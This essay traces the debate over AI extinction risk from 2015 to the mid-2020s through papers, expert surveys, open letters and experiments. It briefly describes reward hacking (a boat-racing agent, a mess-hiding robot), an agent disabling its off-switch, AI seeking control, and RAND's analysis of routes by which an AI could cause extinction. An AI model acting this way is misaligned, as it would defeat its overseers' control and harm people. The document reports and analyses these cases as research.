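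"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) compared long-term research on AI safety to home insurance. The chance of building superintelligent AI need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The paper argued that few researchers could be confident the chance was negligible, given the poor record of such predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The comparison with insurance is imperfect, though, because a homeowner knows that the policy will pay out, while nobody knew whether research in 2015 would be of any use for machines that did not yet exist.

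### Concrete problems

An answer to that doubt came in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of the six, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had been in Puerto Rico as graduate students. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Its main example is an office cleaning robot, which can go wrong in five ways:

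- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the dirt (a side effect).
- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask its owner about every object, so it has to guess whether a stray phone is rubbish (limited oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It learned its habits in a factory, and some of them are dangerous in an office (changed conditions).

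Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each problem. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could build a simulated room where an agent earns points for moving a block, with vases in the way that don't affect its score. The researcher would count the broken vases, then try a new training method and count again with different obstacles.

This made the worry respectable because other laboratories could repeat the test, and a method could fail it. A doctoral student could publish the result without having an opinion on superintelligence, and a company about to sell robots had its own reasons to care. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the more extreme scenarios but argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without them.

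In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same reappearing targets, though it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. A year later Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of small grid puzzles, including one in which an agent could protect its score by pressing a button that disabled its off-switch. Neither of the two standard learning algorithms they tested behaved safely on all the puzzles.

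An agent in a grid has no concept of an off-switch, and the button is only a square that leads to more points. This supports the claim that resistance to being switched off needs no survival instinct, but the designers of such a simple game could also remove the problem by changing the scoring. No system that could be built in 2016 understood its overseers well enough to attempt a treacherous turn. The field became respectable partly by setting aside that possibility, which had worried Bostrom most.

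### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had served on the 2009 panel and was chief scientist at Baidu by 2015, made the best-remembered objection. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

The joke implies that the problem is very far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. The first claim was a fair opinion for someone who saw every day what AI could not do. The second also had some merit, since a housing policy for Mars drafted in 2015 would have been wrong about nearly everything. Russell later replied that nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily to make AI as capable as possible. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. *Concrete Problems* also made the second claim harder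 to maintain by listing problems that researchers could work on, although nobody could be sure this work would help with superintelligence.

A more official rejection came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, a programme that Horvitz had founded to commission a report on AI every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed 18 topics for the programme, including loss of control. He wanted research into whether "such dystopic outcomes" were possible and how to make them less likely, and added that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted".

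The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, appeared in 2016. Its panel of 17 concentrated on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel also stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, 2020). Many researchers agreed that no such robots were on the horizon. The claim that they were probably impossible was much stronger, and it surprised Russell because AI researchers had long aimed at human-level machines and beyond. He complained that the panel gave no argument for it. The panel may have meant only robots like those in films, which it mentioned in the same sentence, but in that case it had not answered Horvitz's question.

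### Two surveys and two headlines

By then both sides were claiming that most experts agreed with them. Müller and Bostrom had sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity. In the table, the years and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the chances of a bad outcome are averages.

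| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 more years | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on human-level AI, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
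| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion", by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, says in its abstract that respondents put the chance of superintelligence turning out badly for humanity at "about one in three". But about two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the largest group of respondents was committed to building human-level AI. The most-cited AI authors put the chance closer to one in five, though only 29 of them answered.

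Sceptics may also have declined to answer the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom checked for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied. Only three then responded, too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented.

Etzioni ran his own survey in March 2016, which the research group AI Impacts summarized in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The AAAI sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, and 80 replied. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni combined the last two groups, described anything over 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and published the result in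 *MIT Technology Review* with a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had not asked the survey's respondents about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", and was therefore counted among the unworried. They added that the same numbers would support a headline saying that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

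The two sets of answers do not really conflict. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, which was 34 years away when Etzioni asked about something harder. Most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could assign a small probability to an early date, but Etzioni's had to choose a single box, and "more than 25 years" covered both 2042 and 2500.

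Dafoe and Russell also overstated their case a little when they wrote that more than half of the top researchers who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That could be as few as 15 people, and "on balance bad" might mean mass unemployment rather than a takeover. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had also told the magazine Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether a danger more than 25 years away deserves work now, which a survey of predicted dates cannot settle.

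A larger survey showed how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences, and 352 answered. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the figure was 122 years, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Forecasts also differed by region, with researchers from Asia expecting the first milestone in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

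### Progress, famous names and money

Technical progress was probably the main reason opinion began to change, and new funding did most to sustain the change. Famous people seem to have had more influence on the public than on researchers.

The evidence that progress in AI caused the growing concern is mainly its timing. At AI's fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006, 41 percent of the 123 people who answered thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought it would take more than 50 years. Deep learning broke through in 2012, and by January 2015 Selman was describing a new mood in the field. But progress does not explain who changed their minds. Ng and LeCun were closer to the breakthroughs than almost anyone and were not persuaded, and Hinton and Bengio did not become prominent public voices on extinction until 2023. Better image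 recognition could persuade researchers that powerful AI was coming sooner, but to worry about it they also needed a reason to think it would be hard to control, which people like Bostrom and Russell provided.

Hawking, Musk and Gates helped sell the book and generate newspaper coverage. None of them was an AI researcher, and Selman did not mention them among his reasons, though few scientists would admit that a celebrity had swayed them. Russell's support was probably more influential inside the field, because it suggested to younger researchers that working on the subject would not ruin their careers.

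Most of the money came too late to have caused the shift that Selman described. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research just after the conference, and by July 2015 the institute had chosen 37 projects to fund. OpenAI launched in December, with safety as part of its stated purpose. These grants and jobs let people who were already worried work on the problem full time. They also gave critics a reason to be suspicious, since people who earn their living by studying a danger have an interest in finding one. In *Prometheus Wired*, published in *New Left Review*, Impett remarked on the "hyperbolic titles" of the new institutes.

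Self-interest does not explain opinion in the wider field well, because few people there received any of this money. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give research on minimising AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted it to have a lower one. When Grace's team asked again in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, 69 percent wanted a higher priority. The question covered every kind of risk, so some respondents may have been thinking of biased software or autonomous weapons.

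By 2021 some people who worried about superintelligent AI had begun to treat disbelief in the risk as something that needed explaining. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) classified the types of doubt, drew parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggested ways to reduce doubt among AI researchers. These parallels make the case for worry look better supported than it was, because people who doubt that vaccines work are disputing measurements, and in 2021 there was no superintelligence to measure.

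## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, the public warnings and the charge of distraction

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year about 100 million people were using it every week. Until then, most people knew AI from films or from news reports about machines that beat champions at board games. Now they could ask ChatGPT to plan a holiday or fix a computer program, and it usually made a fair attempt. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. Superintelligent machines had become much easier to imagine, though the argument for worrying about them had hardly changed since Bostrom's book.

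On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's 2015 letter had avoided the subject of superintelligence, but this one asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun refused because he disagreed with its premise. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

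Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine on 29 March he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke it. At a White House briefing the next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the line about everyone dying and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, and she complimented him on his delivery. Doocy's deadpan question invited a laugh, so the reaction is weak evidence of what anyone there believed, although a press secretary would hardly have risked laughing at a forecast of deaths from a new virus.

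### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, then 75, had been gloomy about AI for years. In 2015 he told Khatchadourian that he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people, but that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. By 2023 he had changed his mind about the date. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told the *Times*, and within days he was predicting five to 20 years, though without much confidence.

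His main reason was that he had come to think machines might have a better way of learning than the brain. For decades Hinton had treated artificial neural networks as crude imitations of the brain and assumed that they would improve as they became more like it. The new language models made him doubt this. By his count, a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and GPT-4 had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. Thousands of copies of a model can also each train on different data and pool what they learn, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out.

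An obvious objection to the comparison of connections is that a language model's wide knowledge may only reflect the amount of text it trains on, which is more than a person could read in many lifetimes. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. The point about sharing is harder to dispute, because computers are better than brains at copying.

Hinton worried partly because he could not see how to keep "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. He also gave a version of step 4 of MIRI's argument, saying that a system that can set its own subgoals will soon notice that getting more control helps with almost all of them.

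Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun, explained his concerns in essays between May and August. *How Rogue AIs May Arise* rests on two hypotheses. The first is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, thanks to advantages such as speed and memory. If both are true, then once the methods are known, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals, and it would be dangerous unless those goals included human wellbeing. Bengio added that some people might deliberately give a system a destructive goal. This danger doesn't depend on step 3 of MIRI's argument, which is about goals going wrong by accident.

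Bengio had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it was likely five to 20 years away. He said that year that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He had known Russell's arguments for years without acting on them, and wrote that researchers find it painful to accept that their work might do great harm.

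Neither man reported a new discovery about whether people could control such machines. They thought superintelligence dangerous largely for the reasons Bostrom and Russell had given in 2014, and the biggest change was in how soon they expected it. LeCun thought the same models would not lead to human-level AI, so he saw no reason to hurry.

### Another film at Camp David

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful AI systems share their safety tests with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not been concerned about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

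Reagan had watched *WarGames* in the same place forty years earlier, but Biden's film probably mattered less. The White House had already summoned the heads of AI companies to discuss safety in May, two months before the film opened. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech, both of which AI could already do. General Vessey had been able to check within a week whether the danger in Reagan's film was real, but nobody could have checked the danger from the Entity in the same way, because nothing like it existed.

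Two days after the order, ministers and officials from 28 countries met for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Turing and Good had worked on wartime codes. The United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It mentions problems of control but not extinction. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had gone further in a prepared speech the week before, seven months after the laughter in Washington. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people need not lose sleep over it.

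### What AI researchers told the surveys

The newest survey suggests that many less famous AI researchers share Hinton and Bengio's unease. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). In 2023 the research group AI Impacts had asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Because the two questions differ, the comparison is only a rough sign of change. People can also want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction.

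AI Impacts has the longest record of surveying AI researchers about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares its surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all three, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The surveys drew 352 replies in 2016 (about 21 percent of those invited), 738 in 2022 (17 percent) and 2,778 in 2023 (15 percent). The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent each time.

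By this measure, researchers became, if anything, slightly less worried during the year of public warnings, even though they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Between 2022 and 2023 the share who gave an extremely bad result at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the average answer fell from 14 to 9 percent. The combined forecast for when such machines would have an even chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, but those from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest.

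In 2023 each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, at random.

| Question in 2023 | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an extremely bad result, as one of five that must add up to 100% | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that failure to control AI causes either of these | 10% | 51% |
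| Chance that AI causes either of these within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because so many people answer 5 or 10 that a small difference between two groups can move the median from one to the other. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to picture, an effect Yudkowsky had noticed in stories. The averages differ more. The general question about extinction averaged 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes, compared with 9 percent when people also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

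Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey, saying it "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". One fear is that worried people are more willing to answer, and such self-selection can distort a survey on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 percent to almost the same question about extinction before the talks.

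In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were offered payment, and that about 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. The best evidence against the complaint is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, and they had no obvious reason to push the figure up. But this also makes the figure a weaker guide to the risk itself, because some respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. They cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38 percent.

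Newspapers mostly left out these qualifications. Of the researchers, 58 percent had given an extremely bad result at least a 5 percent chance. Semafor reported that nearly 58 percent agreed that AI "could trigger catastrophic consequences", a description that also fits anyone who gave such a result a 1 percent chance.

A rival survey seemed to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. They objected to asking researchers for probabilities, which in their view treats people as prophets and hides how uncertain they are, so they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of answers named existential risk. One respondent said the problem was what people would do with much stupider AI, not a machine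 like HAL 9000 or Skynet. Ananya Karanam, who worked on the survey, published a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

That reply claims too much. No worry dominated the answers, and the most common, malicious use, came to only 10.6 percent. Bias came to 4.5 percent, which hardly shows that AI researchers are unconcerned about it. Another 4 percent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, which underlies most fears of a takeover. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can, without contradiction, worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found the same ranking. In that survey, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed.

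### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru had left Google in a dispute over the paper. The group objected to the citation, and in a statement on 31 March 2023 called it dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers and took other people's data. That summer Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that the real threat lay in harms such as discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages.

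*Nature* took the same side in a June editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also suggested that such talk suits technology companies. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, reports interviews with experts who already thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from more pressing issues.

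With its premises written out, the argument goes something like this:

1. The public, politicians and funders can pay attention to only so many things.
2. Talk of extinction takes up much of the attention that they give to AI.
3. That attention would otherwise go to present harms.
4. Harms that get less attention get less money and weaker laws.
5. Present harms are certain and extinction is speculation, so this is a bad exchange.

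Premise 1 is plainly true, and premise 2 was a reasonable description of the spring of 2023, but premise 3 is weak. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about extinction might otherwise have read about football, rather than about another danger of AI. Alarm about one danger of a technology can also make people more suspicious of the technology in general, which draws attention to its other dangers.

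The philosopher Huw Price attacked premise 5 in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the real chance nearer 1 in 100. The *Challenger* explosion killed seven people. If AI had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000. Price concludes that *Nature* would have needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss the warnings as "fearmongering", but had no body of expertise to justify such confidence.

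One difficulty with this principle is that anyone can demand attention for an invented terrible disaster, however silly. Price replies that the chances experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the surveys, but the reply relies heavily on numbers that come partly from people who have barely considered the question. Price argues more convincingly that regulators can deal with both kinds of danger, and that rules made now may limit what anyone can do later. But none of this addresses premise 3. If warnings about extinction did cause legislators to neglect victims of biased software, that would be harmful even if the warnings were correct.

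### Testing it with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

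The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present dangers, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Only the third experiment used all three.

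The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about ordinary readers, the headlines should also have lowered the same people's ratings of present harms. The table gives the change compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

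| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one row gives the distraction argument any support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That result deserves some weight, but the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one of each kind, found no such drop. Across the groups, people in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential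 ones, and more likely to do so.

Hoes announced the paper on social media by saying that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The phrase is itself a frame, since it dismisses the extinction warnings for resembling films, a resemblance the experiments did not examine. If the phrase reveals a bias, it is against the people whom the results help to defend, which makes the finding a little easier to trust. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

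Reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than months of news, and the effects might build up or fade over time. The rating scales also don't reflect the scarcity in premise 1, because a person can give every danger a ten. A minister with limited time, a foundation with a fixed budget and an editor with one front page all have to choose between dangers, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study any of them. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people's opinions of each danger than about which danger gets onto the agenda, in McCombs and Shaw's sense.

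The actions of politicians and funders in 2023 offer some mixed evidence on the charge of distraction. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unexpected advances or loss of control, and only one with effects on society such as bias and threats to democracy. The British government said that other international bodies were already handling those effects. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, objected to the narrow focus in a speech in London during the summit. When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

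Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned in October that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislators' attention. But she called the order "quite comprehensive". In August the Ford Foundation had awarded her organisation $1.33 million over three years, more than twice the foundation's largest previous grant to it. Foundations decide slowly, so the grant may reflect opinions formed before the spring.

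Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, had once made the distraction argument himself. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the argument held for policy either. He said that since the executive order, campaigners focused on extinction risk and those focused on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

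## The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, a San Francisco non-profit called the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a signed statement of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The comparison made the fear of superintelligence more respectable by grouping it with dangers that nobody considers fiction.

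### Who signed, and what they signed

The CAIS statement drew signatures from people who had not signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the three leading AI companies, all signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. Neither Musk nor anyone from Meta, where LeCun worked, was among them.

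Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, kept the statement to one sentence because a longer text can bury its main message and "people might object to small details". Altman had objected to the pause letter on such grounds, as he thought it lacked technical nuance. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it did leave out the pause. Meyer suspected that this suited the executives, because the warning made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain why people with nothing to sell also signed. One of them, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

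The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to make the subject easier to raise, partly by creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A researcher who privately gave extinction a 5 percent chance, as many had in the AI Impacts surveys, could now say so publicly and cite Hinton's signature.

Journalists often reported the sentence as an equation. Engadget's headline was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, and TechTarget wrote that the signatories' statement "bluntly equates" the dangers. They had some excuse, because CAIS had put "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" at the top of its own announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The sentence itself is vaguer, and a reader could take it to mean any of these:

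- An AI catastrophe would be as severe as a pandemic or a nuclear war.
- It is about as likely.
- Governments should give it the same priority.
- Governments should deal with it in similar ways, such as treaties and inspections.

The signatories committed themselves only to something like the claim about priority, and even there they did not write "equal".

### Severity

Read literally, the sentence ranks AI above pandemics and nuclear war, because it mentions extinction only in connection with AI. A disaster can be enormous without causing extinction. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might end humanity, also distinguishes global catastrophes that would lead to extinction from those that would not.

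In 2025 a team at RAND, the think tank where Willis Ware had worried about computer security, studied whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Vermeer and two colleagues then tried to prove this wrong. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could, by three routes:

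- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to get to communities that had cut themselves off.
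- **Climate.** People could survive ordinary global warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. They could not survive a few hundred megatons of certain much stronger greenhouse gases, which is less than the weight of plastic that factories make each year.

The hypothesis therefore failed for two of the three routes, though the team thought each would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get help from humans, hide its actions, and keep operating after human society collapsed. Vermeer concluded that "it is not absurd to say it could" happen.

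The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods that RAND's staff had thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. The group argued that an AI that had taken control could likewise wipe out humanity later, by any method and at any speed.

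The point about conquest is a good one, because the argument for takeover does not require a massacre first. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it, so the example does not remove RAND's condition about physical control. One reader objected that the reply had shifted the claim from extinction to loss of control. The CAIS statement also refers to extinction, so RAND did test the claim that the signatories made.

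If RAND is right about warheads, some people would survive a nuclear war, so the three dangers are not equally severe. A hostile superintelligence might deliberately track down survivors, which a virus cannot do.

### Probability

Comparing the three probabilities is only fair if the same people estimate all of them, and few surveys have asked people to do so. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll at an Oxford conference on such risks. The median guesses for human extinction by 2100 were 5 percent from superintelligent AI, 2 percent from an engineered pandemic, 1 percent from nuclear war and 0.05 percent from a natural pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably also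 worry about them more than most. The median guess for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology was also 5 percent, though hardly anyone now ranks them beside AI.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The figures are his personal judgements, offered as rough orders of magnitude, and existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction.

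The most careful attempt at this comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, it rewarded participants on questions about distant dates for predicting what the others would say.

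The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from three write-ups of the results. Rose Hadshar's covers AI, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* covers nuclear weapons, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers pathogens. For pathogens, the table adds together the forecasts for natural and engineered ones. "Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

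| Outcome and forecasters | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 12% | 8% | 3.85% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% |
| Extinction, domain experts | 3% | 0.55% | 1.01% |

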